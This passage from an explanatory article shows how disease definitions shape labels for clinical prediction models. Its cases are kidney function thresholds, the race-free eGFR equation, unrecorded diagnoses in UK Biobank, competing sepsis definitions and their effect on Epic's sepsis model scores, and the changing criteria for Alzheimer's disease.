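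The choice of threshold greatly affects how many people are counted as having reduced kidney function. *Prevalence of reduced eGFR in European adults* (Astley, Chesnaye and colleagues, 2025) applied several thresholds to blood results from 2.5 million people. Among those over 65, 45% had reduced function under the fixed threshold of 60 and 19% under the age bands. The figure fell to 15% or 10% when the threshold was set at the 5th or 2.5th percentile of healthy people of the same age and sex. Among those under 40, the fixed threshold gave the lower figure, less than 1% compared with 7% at the 5th percentile. Under the age bands, a man with a steady reading of 50 has kidney disease at 64 and later stops having it only because he is older. Among men in the study, the share with reduced function under the bands was 6.9% at 65 and 3.1% at 70.

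### Taking race out of the kidney equation

Until 2021, the standard American equation gave Black patients a higher estimated filtration rate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. Its developers added the adjustment because Black participants in earlier studies had, on average, more creatinine at the same measured filtration. Critics objected that race is a social category, and that dividing everyone into Black and non-Black ignores the variety within each group. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that some specialists thought removing race would sacrifice accuracy to politics. A joint task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a race-free equation in 2021, and the US transplant network has required it since July 2022.

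In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the old and new equations with directly measured filtration in 4,050 people. The old equation overestimated filtration in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. Deleting the race adjustment, as some hospitals had done, underestimated it by 7.1. The new equation, which the team refitted without race, underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else.

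If a Black patient's true filtration is 62 and the equations are off by exactly these medians, the old equation gives about 66, the old equation without its adjustment gives 55, and the new one gives 58. The last two values are below 60, in the kidney-disease range. A non-Black patient with a true value of 58 moves out of that range, from about 58.5 under the old equation to 62 under the new one. The gap in error between the two groups is larger with the new equation than with the old one (7.6 units against 3.2), so the argument for the new equation depends partly on fairness and on which errors do more harm. Overestimating filtration can delay care, while underestimating it can lead to unneeded diagnoses and keep a patient off useful drugs. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the equations more accurate and narrowed the gap.

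*Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* cites an analysis of US survey data in which the 2021 equation raised kidney-disease diagnoses by 11% among Black adults and lowered them by 20% among others. European laboratories have largely not adopted it. Their federation, according to *CYSTATIN C*, still supports the 2009 equation, without the adjustment for Black patients. A developer who pools American and European records, or American records from before and after 2021, will have labels that mean different things unless someone recalculates every value from the creatinine with the same equation.

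### Haemoglobin in women and men

WHO defines anaemia as haemoglobin below 13 g/dL in men and below 12 in women, so a reading of 12.5 counts as anaemia only in a man. Women have lower haemoglobin on average, so Boorse's theory supports a lower cut-off for them. But part of the difference comes from iron lost in menstruation, and iron deficiency is treatable. If many women are short of iron, a cut-off based on what is typical of women will make a mild shortage look normal. Someone who defines disease by harm would ask at what level women start to feel unwell, and whether iron helps them.

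Small changes to this threshold matter because many people are close to it. Of 7,600 people whom Jeong and colleagues found below the anaemia thresholds, 3,999 were less than 0.5 g/dL below. Lowering both cut-offs by 0.5 g/dL would remove more than half of the cases. Schwartz's line-drawing problem therefore affects enough cases here for a developer to notice.

### What the records left out

UK Biobank's data can show how many people have a disease that doctors missed, which ordinary records cannot, because it tested participants' blood when they enrolled, between 2006 and 2010, whether or not anyone thought they needed it. Jeong and colleagues studied the 186,449 participants whose general-practice records covered at least the year before enrolment. They looked for any earlier sign of each condition, which could be a diagnosis code, a relevant prescription or the participant's own report.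 An iron prescription counted as a record of anaemia, though using treatment as a label causes more trouble in sepsis. For kidney disease to count as present in the blood tests, they required two estimates of filtration rate below 60 mL/min/1.73 m², one from creatinine and one from cystatin C.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a value in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
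| Of these, people with no earlier record | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Share of the unrecorded who gained a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Share who gained one within a year of a first abnormal result at their general practice | 81% | 37% | 38% |

Most of the people whose condition was never recorded saw a doctor. General practices in England and Wales retested between 85% and 97% of them, depending on the condition. Among those whose test results indicated kidney disease, 70% had at least one further abnormal result on file.

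### When a missing record is not a mistake

One abnormal value is not enough for a diagnosis. When UK Biobank called some participants back in 2012 and 2013, many of those with an earlier abnormal value and still no recorded diagnosis had returned to normal. Only 10 of 23 were still in the diabetes range, 43 of 61 in the kidney disease range and 117 of 452 in the anaemia range. These shares probably understate how often abnormal values last, since people whose results stayed abnormal had more chances to be diagnosed and leave the group. Still, a researcher who labels people from one blood sample will include many whose next sample would be normal. According to *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates*, the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how common diseases are worldwide, uses a single sample to identify kidney disease.

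Whether a reading falls in the diabetes range also depends on the laboratory. Near the threshold, UK Biobank's HbA1c results are slightly lower than those from general practices, so a UK Biobank reading of 46 mmol/mol corresponds to about 48 in general practice. When Jeong and colleagues applied a published correction, the number of people in the diabetes range rose from 6,663 to 7,928.

Doctors' judgement about borderline values probably accounts for some missing records too. Among people with anaemia, 23% of those less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold had it recorded within five years, compared with 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below. A doctor who agrees with Delanaye might deliberately leave an 80-year-old's filtration of 55 unrecorded. But judgement about single borderline results cannot explain all the missing records. After a second abnormal kidney result at least 90 days after the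 first, which is roughly the guideline criterion, only 36% of patients had a diagnosis recorded within a year. For anaemia the figure was 24%. The study cannot separate sensible restraint from neglect. It also cannot show how much the unrecorded people would have gained from a diagnosis, because that depends on how well treatment works for them.

### Who gained a record sooner

Among people with unrecorded anaemia, those from poorer areas and non-white participants gained a record sooner. Within five years, 36% of those from the most deprived fifth of areas had gained one, against 25% from the least deprived fifth. The figures were 44% for non-white participants and 30% for white participants. Older people and those who had had a haemoglobin test in the year before enrolment also gained records sooner.

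Severity did not explain these differences. Removing the codes for inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease, which are more common in non-white participants, reduced the gap between non-white and white participants only from 14 points to 11. More contact with doctors may be part of the reason, but Jeong and colleagues could not establish this.

The pattern did not carry over to the other conditions. For kidney disease, only earlier testing made a clear difference. For diabetes, the simple comparisons showed no clear gaps. After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, non-white participants seemed to have their diabetes recorded more slowly, but when the researchers also adjusted for severity, that difference could have been due to chance. So a developer could not correct the records for all three conditions by assuming that they always miss the same groups.

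### What models learned from the records

The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. The models used records from the year before enrolment, including age, sex, contacts with doctors and diagnosis codes, but not the enrolment blood results. Some were trained on the recorded label, and others on the measured label in people with no record. The researchers ranked people without a record who were not in the training data, treated the top 10% as tested, and counted how many of them had a disease-range value.

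Gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees, found fewer people with disease-range values when trained on recorded diagnoses than when trained on blood values. They found 26% fewer people with values in the diabetes range, 23% fewer in the kidney disease range and 29% fewer in the anaemia range. To find each case of anaemia, the clinic would need 15 tests using the model trained on diagnoses, 11 using the one trained on blood values and 33 if it picked people at random.

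Logistic regression, a simpler method, gave similar gaps for diabetes (22%) and anaemia (21%) but none for kidney disease. The researchers attribute the lack of a kidney disease gap to the blood-value model, which had only about 500 positive examples and hundreds of sparse inputs to learn from. Without the sparse inputs, the gap was 17%.

The gap grew when the team counted only more serious values, to 48% for haemoglobin below 11 g/dL and to 32% for an HbA1c of at least 53. This suggests that the extra cases were not only borderline ones that a doctor might rightly ignore.

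Training the diabetes model on blood values instead of the recorded label raised the share of unrecorded non-white cases it found from 32% to 89%, but made no real difference for white participants. The gain came from selecting 74% of unrecorded non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% under the recorded label. Under both labels, only about 3% of those tested had a diabetes-range value. Some of those who did may not have had unusual blood sugar, because South Asian and Black people can have a higher HbA1c than white people at the same glucose level. The dispute about HbA1c therefore affects a model trained on the measured label, just as doctors' habits affect one trained on the recorded label.

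### Why the best predictor of anaemia diagnoses was the worst at detecting anaemia

Researchers who don't have blood tests for everyone often check a model against later diagnoses. Jeong and colleagues checked models against both later diagnoses and the blood sample taken at enrolment, and for anaemia the boosting models ranked differently on the two checks.

| Training label | AUROC for low haemoglobin at enrolment | AUROC for a diagnosis within five years | Cases found per 1,000 tested |
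|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.655 | 0.642 | 65 |
| Combined (recorded or measured) | 0.678 | 0.648 | 76 |
| Measured | 0.710 | 0.634 | 92 |
| Incident (diagnosis within five years) | 0.628 | 0.696 | 68 |

The incident model ranked first at predicting diagnoses and last at detecting low haemoglobin, because few people both had low haemoglobin at enrolment and gained a diagnosis later. About 85% of the roughly 9,200 people who gained a first anaemia record within five years had normal haemoglobin at enrolment, but they were positive examples in training. Most people with low haemoglobin but no anaemia record at enrolment gained no diagnosis in that time, so they became negative examples. The model learned to identify people who would later become anaemic and come to a doctor's attention.

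This reversal did not occur for diabetes. Doctors recorded 81% of the initially unrecorded cases within five years, and many people who were diagnosed later already had raised HbA1c at enrolment. The measured and incident models were about equally good at detecting a diabetes-range value, with AUROCs of 0.680 and 0.677. Later diagnoses are therefore a fair substitute for a blood test when doctors record the condition quickly and almost completely. But a team that used later diagnoses to choose an anaemia model would have picked one that found about a quarter fewer cases than the best available model.

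### Treating a missing diagnosis as unknown

Standard training treats everyone without a recorded diagnosis as healthy. Positive-unlabelled learning treats people with a recorded diagnosis as positive examples and everyone else as unknown, because those without one include both healthy people and people with undiagnosed disease.

Suppose *p* is the probability that a person with certain characteristics has the condition, *g* is the probability that they have a record of it, and *c* is the share of people with the condition who have a record. If everyone with a record has the condition, then *g* = *c* × *p*. A model can learn *g* from the records, and dividing by *c* gives *p*. The standard version of this correction, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, assumes that *c* is the same for everyone. The correction then raises everyone's estimated risk but leaves their order unchanged,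 so a clinic that tests the 10% of people with the highest estimated risk would test the same people as before.

The order changes when *c* differs between people. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each have 100 recorded diagnoses. If doctors record 80% of cases in the first group, 125 people have the condition, and 25 of the 900 without a record are undiagnosed, or about 3%. If they record 40% in the second, 250 people have the condition, and 150 of the 900 are undiagnosed, or about 17%. Testing people without a record is therefore six times as likely to find a case in the second group, but a model trained on the records would assign both groups the same average risk.

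Jeong and colleagues could check whether *c* was constant because they had everyone's blood results. Among people in the diabetes range, they used earlier records to predict who would already have a diagnosis. The share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the lowest tenth of predictions to 98% in the highest, whereas a constant *c* would have kept it at about 81% throughout. Kidney disease and anaemia showed the same pattern less strongly.

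Nobody could have discovered this without blood results. Both of the imaginary groups have 100 diagnoses per 1,000 people, and the records alone cannot show whether a group has less disease or has a smaller share of its disease diagnosed. Methods that let *c* vary must therefore add another assumption about how it varies.

When the researchers used the blood results to estimate *c* for different kinds of people, the correction helped. For anaemia with boosting, it raised the number of cases found per 1,000 tests from 67 to 81, though training directly on the blood values found 90. They also tried using the blood results of a random 10% of the training group. For diabetes and kidney disease, training directly on those results did as well as the correction, and for anaemia it did better. A team that can afford to test a random sample may do best to train directly on the results.

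*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need such a sample. The method models each person as having no disease, early disease or late disease, and assumes that doctors test some groups more than others in the early stage but equally in the late stage. It then estimates how many diagnoses the less-tested group would have had if doctors had tested it as often as the more-tested one. In British records, the odds of having a urine albumin test within six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for people without it. An ordinary kidney-risk model predicted too few cases among people without diabetes, with a ratio of cases to predictions of 1.55. The correction brought the ratio to 1.01.

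Nobody can observe the diagnoses that people would have had under different testing, so the 1.01 depends on an estimate. Simulations give a firmer test because the researchers know the truth, and in them the ratio improved from 1.34 to 1.02. The method assumes that tests are perfect and that the disease never improves. These are strong assumptions, since 18 of the 61 people with unrecorded kidney disease whom UK Biobank remeasured no longer had results in the disease range.

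### When the input contains the answer

If a developer labels everyone with an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol or more as diabetic and also gives the model HbA1c as an input, the model only has to learn that threshold to score almost perfectly. It will be useless for finding undiagnosed diabetes, because anyone who has the blood result can compare it with 48 without a model.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *CardioMeta*, measured how much this kind of shortcut can improve a score. They trained a model on an American health survey to identify diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The average AUROC was 0.839 when they withheld the variables that defined each label, such as HbA1c, fasting glucose and diabetes drugs for diabetes, and 0.899 when they included them. A model that had fully recovered the defining rules should score closer to 1, but a reader could still mistake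 the higher score for skill at finding hidden disease.

A model can still have part of a label's definition in its inputs when the blood value is withheld. The equation for kidney filtration includes age and sex, so a model that knows a patient's age has part of the formula behind the label. Leaving age out would not be sensible, because kidney function does fall with age. A record that a doctor ordered a test can also reveal the label, even without the result. Among the UK Biobank participants with diabetes-range HbA1c, 99% of those tested for HbA1c in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the others. Jeong and colleagues therefore removed the codes for these tests from the models' inputs, along with the enrolment results.

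## Sepsis under competing definitions

No test confirms sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, so researchers can't check doctors' records of it against a blood sample, as they could for diabetes in UK Biobank. Anyone labelling sepsis cases has to apply a written rule to hospital records, and researchers, regulators and public health agencies have written different rules. Hospitals want software that warns of sepsis early because studies have linked each hour's delay in treatment to a rise of about 4% in deaths.

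### From inflammation to organ failure

A conference in 1991 defined sepsis as an infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation, known as the SIRS criteria (for systemic inflammatory response syndrome):

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- fast breathing, or low carbon dioxide in the blood
- a white blood cell count that is unusually high or low, or includes many immature cells

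Someone with flu, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 95 meets the SIRS-based definition of sepsis. In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (2016), a task force of 19 specialists unanimously rejected the SIRS criteria as a way to identify sepsis. Many hospital patients meet the criteria without ever having an infection. The criteria also miss people who are very ill. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight intensive-care patients with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two of the SIRS signs.

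The task force redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. This fits Boorse's and Wakefield's theories better than the old definition, since a fever can be part of the body's normal defences. But the task force acknowledged that no clinical measure captures a "dysregulated" response, so it used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) as a substitute. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. Under the new rule, called Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the SOFA score rises by at least two points.

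The task force compared candidate criteria by how well they predicted death and long stays in intensive care. Among 148,907 patients with suspected infection in Pennsylvania, the AUROC for death in hospital was 0.74 for SOFA and 0.64 for SIRS in intensive care, and 0.79 for SOFA and 0.76 for SIRS elsewhere. This is good evidence that SOFA identifies infected patients who are in danger, but weaker evidence that they have sepsis, because an infected patient's organs can fail for other reasons.

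### Rules for grading hospitals and counting cases

Two American agencies use other rules. One is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance and grades hospitals on their sepsis care with a measure called SEP-1 that still uses the SIRS criteria. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the SEP-1 rule as two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another.

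The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention count sepsis cases with a rule called the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE). It requires a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood), a sustained course of antibiotics, and organ dysfunction at about the same time. Requiring a sustained course excludes patients whose doctors started antibiotics as a precaution and soon stopped.

Suppose a man with pneumonia has a normal temperature and pulse, but his kidneys deteriorate enough to raise his SOFA score by two points. His doctors take a blood culture, give him a short course of antibiotics and send him home. He has sepsis under Sepsis-3, but not under SEP-1, because he has fewer than two SIRS signs, or under ASE, because his course of antibiotics was too short.

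### The 2025 revision of the organ score

SOFA dates from 1996, and the 2016 task force asked for an update. SOFA-2, released in October 2025, accounts for newer treatments and changes many cut-offs. Its lung score can use a fingertip oxygen reading when there is no arterial blood sample, and its kidney score is based on urine output relative to body weight. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* reports that SOFA-2 predicted death in intensive care slightly better than the original, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.77.

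In *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the Sepsis-3 rule to 74,615 American and Dutch intensive-care patients with suspected infection, using both the original SOFA score and SOFA-2. The label was the same under both scores for 89.6% of patients, while 6.8% had sepsis only under SOFA-2 and 3.5% only under the original. The share with sepsis rose only from 48.7% to 52.0%, but 7,749 patients changed label. Nearly one in five patients labelled septic under at least one score had sepsis under only one of them.

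Death rates do not show which version classified these patients correctly. In intensive care, 9.2% of patients with sepsis only under SOFA-2 died, compared with 8.3% of those with sepsis only under the original score. The rate was 6.7% for patients with sepsis under neither version and 15.6% for those with sepsis under both. Zhu and colleagues recommend using both scores until experts revise the sepsis criteria.

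The effect of the revision also varies between hospitals. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the share of intensive-care patients with sepsis from 45.5% to 49.0%. But among 516 emergency patients in Chongqing, China, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, counted 319 cases under SIRS, 269 under the original SOFA and 249 under SOFA-2. Everyone with sepsis under SOFA-2 also had it under the original, so the revision only removed cases. This is probably partly because SOFA-2 is stricter about mild breathing problems, and the number of patients who scored zero for their lungs rose from 221 to 336.

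Switching from SOFA to SOFA-2 changes the score far more often than the sepsis label. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, 24.5% of patients had the same total under both versions on their first day in intensive care, and 60.2% had a lower total under SOFA-2. A model that uses the SOFA score as an input would therefore receive different numbers for most patients after a hospital switched to SOFA-2.

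### One model scored under three definitions

Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software, also sells one of the most widely used sepsis models. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate evaluations of the model's first version found an AUROC of 0.63 with a label based on SEP-1, 0.77 with Sepsis-3 and 0.83 with diagnosis codes. The evaluations came from different hospitals, so the definitions cannot explain all of the difference. When the 0.63 result appeared in 2021, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind it, attributed the disagreement with Epic to how each side defined the onset of sepsis, and called Epic's definition, based on billing codes, "imprecise" (Medical Xpress, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 2021).

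Dutta and colleagues removed the difference between hospitals by testing one model on one set of patients under all three rules. They studied the second version of Epic's model, which each health system trains on its own records. Their health system, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, had trained it to predict Sepsis-3. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and doctors did not see the scores. The study covered 198,494 hospital encounters, including emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home.

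Besides AUROC, the team reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Lowering a model's cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, because more of the alarms are false. The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and the area under it is roughly the model's average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC about equal to the incidence, the share of encounters with sepsis, so its score changes with the definition of sepsis, while its AUROC stays at about 0.5.

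| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1 and its highest AUPRC under Sepsis-3. It ranked SEP-1 cases higher relative to other patients, but there were fewer than half as many of them as Sepsis-3 cases, so there were more false alarms per case. Dividing AUPRC by its chance level puts SEP-1 first, but this ratio favors rarer conditions because their maximum ratio is higher. Predicted risk matched actual risk best under Sepsis-3. The median warning was longest under SEP-1, at 4.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for Sepsis-3 and 1.4 for ASE.

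Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance was highest for Sepsis-3. That conclusion is fair if false alarms matter most, but a company could truthfully advertise the 0.94. Neither figure shows which rule comes closest to real sepsis.

The precision at one cut-off shows what a high AUROC can mean on a ward. At a score of 9, the one that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, recall was 82.4% and the false-positive rate (the share of patients without sepsis whom the model flags) was 19.3%. The published precision of 11.4% follows from these figures and the incidence:

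- Of the 5,832 encounters with sepsis, the model flagged 82.4%, or about 4,806.
- Of the 192,662 without sepsis, it flagged 19.3%, or about 37,184.
- Precision was therefore 4,806 / (4,806 + 37,184) = 11.4%.

Staff would have to assess nearly nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would flag more than a fifth of everyone who came in.

The patients who went home also affect the model's scores. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of these patients were easy to rank low because few had sepsis under any rule. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the model's AUROC was only 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for ASE. Of those who went home, 374 had sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 44 did under SEP-1 and 6 under ASE. The ASE count is probably so low because few people who leave an emergency department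 have a sustained course of antibiotics on the hospital's records.

### When sepsis begins

A model that warns of sepsis also needs a time of onset, and the Sepsis-3 criteria do not specify one. Suppose doctors take a patient's blood cultures at 8 a.m. and start antibiotics at 10 a.m., and her SOFA score rises by two points at 6 p.m. Some researchers date her sepsis to the organ failure at 6 p.m. Others date it to the suspicion of infection, which they place at the time of the cultures, 8 a.m. A third group uses whichever comes first, which is also 8 a.m. here but would be 2 a.m. if her SOFA score had risen then. An alarm at noon would be six hours early by the first definition and four hours late by the other two.

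Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tested all three readings on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They trained three kinds of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead: gradient boosting, a neural network, and a survival model, which estimates how soon an event will happen. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the reading of onset and how far from the suspected infection they looked for organ failure. The table gives the AUROCs. Figures in brackets come from a second analysis that used the same exclusions for every reading.

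| Onset | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 0.832 (0.832) | 0.805 (0.796) | 0.799 (0.785) |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 (0.851) | 0.856 (0.805) | 0.844 (0.795) |
| Whichever is earlier | 0.829 (0.829) | 0.793 (0.793) | 0.780 (0.780) |

Changing the reading changed the AUROC by up to 0.06, while changing the model changed it by up to 0.05. Gradient boosting was the best model under every reading, but its AUROC of 0.829 under the "whichever is earlier" reading was lower than the survival model's 0.844 under "suspected infection". A reader who saw these two figures in separate papers would conclude that the survival model was better.

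Much of the gap between readings comes from which patients they include. The researchers excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care. The "whichever is earlier" reading gives the earliest onset times, so it excludes the most patients, and sepsis seems to be harder to predict in those who remain. When the team applied that reading's exclusions to all three, the gap between readings shrank to between 1 and 2 points, smaller than the gap of about 5 points between models. Results from different papers are still hard to compare, because each paper's reading also determines its patients.

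*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies, of which 12 used older definitions based on inflammation, 9 used Sepsis-3 and one used labels from intensive-care doctors. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some researchers left out many of the patients without it. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and still found widely varying definitions. Researchers sometimes have to change a definition to fit the available records. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* had to adjust the Sepsis-3 rule because it had no microbiology data.

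Even a precise onset time may be the wrong target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The median warning in Dutta and colleagues' study came 3.4 hours before onset. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can predict the label hours ahead and still warn later than doctors would want to start treatment.

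### Labels that contain doctors' suspicions

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and both Sepsis-3 and ASE use these orders to identify sepsis. If a model's inputs also include the orders, or other tests and drugs that often accompany them, it can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects infection. Researchers call this label leakage. Jeong and colleagues removed test orders from their diabetes model's inputs for a similar reason. In sepsis, however, the orders are also part of the label, so removing them from the inputs solves only part of the problem.

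Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the apparent performance of Epic's first model came from predictions made after doctors had acted. They used 77,582 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and labelled patients septic if they met either ASE or SEP-1. They counted four orders as signs that doctors had recognised the problem: intravenous fluids, antibiotics, blood cultures, and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then took each patient's highest score up to each of three moments.

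| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model's precision was 5%, the same as a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from earlier predictions having less data, rather than from leakage. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model, which had antibiotics among its inputs, fell further, which suggests that the model depended more on what doctors were doing. The four orders are also an imperfect sign that doctors had recognized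 sepsis, since they give fluids and antibiotics for many other reasons.

Epic's second version did better on this kind of test. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC did not fall for Sepsis-3 or ASE and fell slightly for SEP-1. But when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition, which fits the culture and antibiotic results but not the lactate result. Lactate matters because it was the most common first order in Kamran and colleagues' sepsis cases, at 47.1%.

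The same restriction, however, raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38. A likely explanation is that it changed which patients were compared. People who have a lactate test are sicker than the average emergency patient. If the analysis consisted mainly of them, sepsis would be more common, which raises AUPRC, and cases would be harder to tell from non-cases, which lowers AUROC. The 0.75 would then reflect a harder set of patients as well as any loss of information from doctors' orders.

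*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports more favourable results for the second version. Across four American health systems, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when measured against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. For lactate alone, the largest drop at any site was 2 points. Among the cases the model caught, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. So the second version probably does more than copy doctors' suspicions, though how much useful warning it gives depends heavily on the hospital.

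Even when a test counts only early predictions, the label still depends on what doctors did. A patient whose infection nobody suspects has no cultures and no antibiotics, so under Sepsis-3 or ASE she is labelled as not having sepsis. If the model flags her, the evaluation counts a false alarm, even though she is the patient an early warning would help most. Anaemia labels had the same problem of selective recording, but there a blood result could reveal the missed cases. Treatment also affects the label through the organ score. A patient on a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, gets three points for circulation under the original SOFA and two under SOFA-2, so the score depends partly on when doctors decide to start the drug.

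Once doctors can see the alerts, the model can affect its own labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders meet the "suspected infection" half of the Sepsis-3 rule. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores. Kamran and colleagues could not, because their hospital was using the alerts. They expected little effect, since an earlier study there had found similar performance after excluding admissions in which alerts could appear.

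Alerts can also make a hospital's results look better than they are. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff more alert to sepsis may have recorded milder cases. For example, if 20 recorded patients die each year, but the number recorded rises from 100 to 150 because staff start recording mild cases they used to miss, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% and the odds of death fall by 38%, even though the alerts have saved no one.

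## Alzheimer's disease defined by biology or by symptoms

Unlike sepsis, Alzheimer's disease involves brain changes that a scan or a blood sample can now detect. Specialists disagree about whether someone with those changes but normal memory has the disease.

In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid collects in plaques between brain cells, and the protein tau forms tangles inside them. Dementia is a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to disrupt daily life. Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable loss that leaves a person independent. Some people with dementia have few plaques or none, and many people with plaques never develop dementia.

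### Forty years of criteria

Under the first formal criteria, published in 1984, a doctor could diagnose "probable" Alzheimer's disease in a patient with dementia after excluding other causes, but only an examination of brain tissue after death could make the diagnosis "definite". The criteria stated that "Diagnosis cannot be determined by laboratory tests", as Kobayashi, Hirata and colleagues (2026) recount in *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease*. According to *Modernizing diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, doctors often ignored the distinction and simply diagnosed Alzheimer's.

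In 2004 researchers first used positron emission tomography (PET) to see plaques in living people, by tracking a radioactive tracer that sticks to amyloid. Three years later the International Working Group, a panel of Alzheimer's researchers, proposed diagnosing the disease from memory loss together with biomarkers, which are measurable signs of processes in the body. In 2011 the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association, a charity, divided the disease into three stages: preclinical (positive biomarkers but no symptoms), mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Doctors still diagnosed mainly from symptoms, and only researchers were to use the preclinical stage.

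In 2018 the National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association removed symptoms from their definition of Alzheimer's disease, so that a person had the disease if biomarkers for both amyloid and tau were abnormal. The committee that wrote the definition said that using it in general medical practice was "premature and inappropriate". In 2024 the Alzheimer's Association and the International Working Group published rival statements, both meant to inform clinical practice.

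The label for a 72-year-old woman with normal memory, an abnormal amyloid scan and normal results on every tau test would depend on the criteria.

| Criteria | Her label |
|---|---|
| 1984 | No disease |
| 2011 | Preclinical Alzheimer's disease, for research only |
| 2018 | Abnormal amyloid, but not Alzheimer's disease |
| Alzheimer's Association, 2024 | Alzheimer's disease |
| International Working Group, 2024 | At risk of Alzheimer's disease |

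*Changing definitions of disease* (Van der Molen, Boenink and colleagues, 2025) counts ten sets of criteria for Alzheimer's disease between 1984 and 2024. Almost every revision made the diagnosis easier to meet, except the International Working Group's 2021 and 2024 versions. The committees hardly ever examined how their earlier criteria had affected patients or research. This is unfortunate because much of the current dispute is about such effects.

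### The case for biomarkers alone

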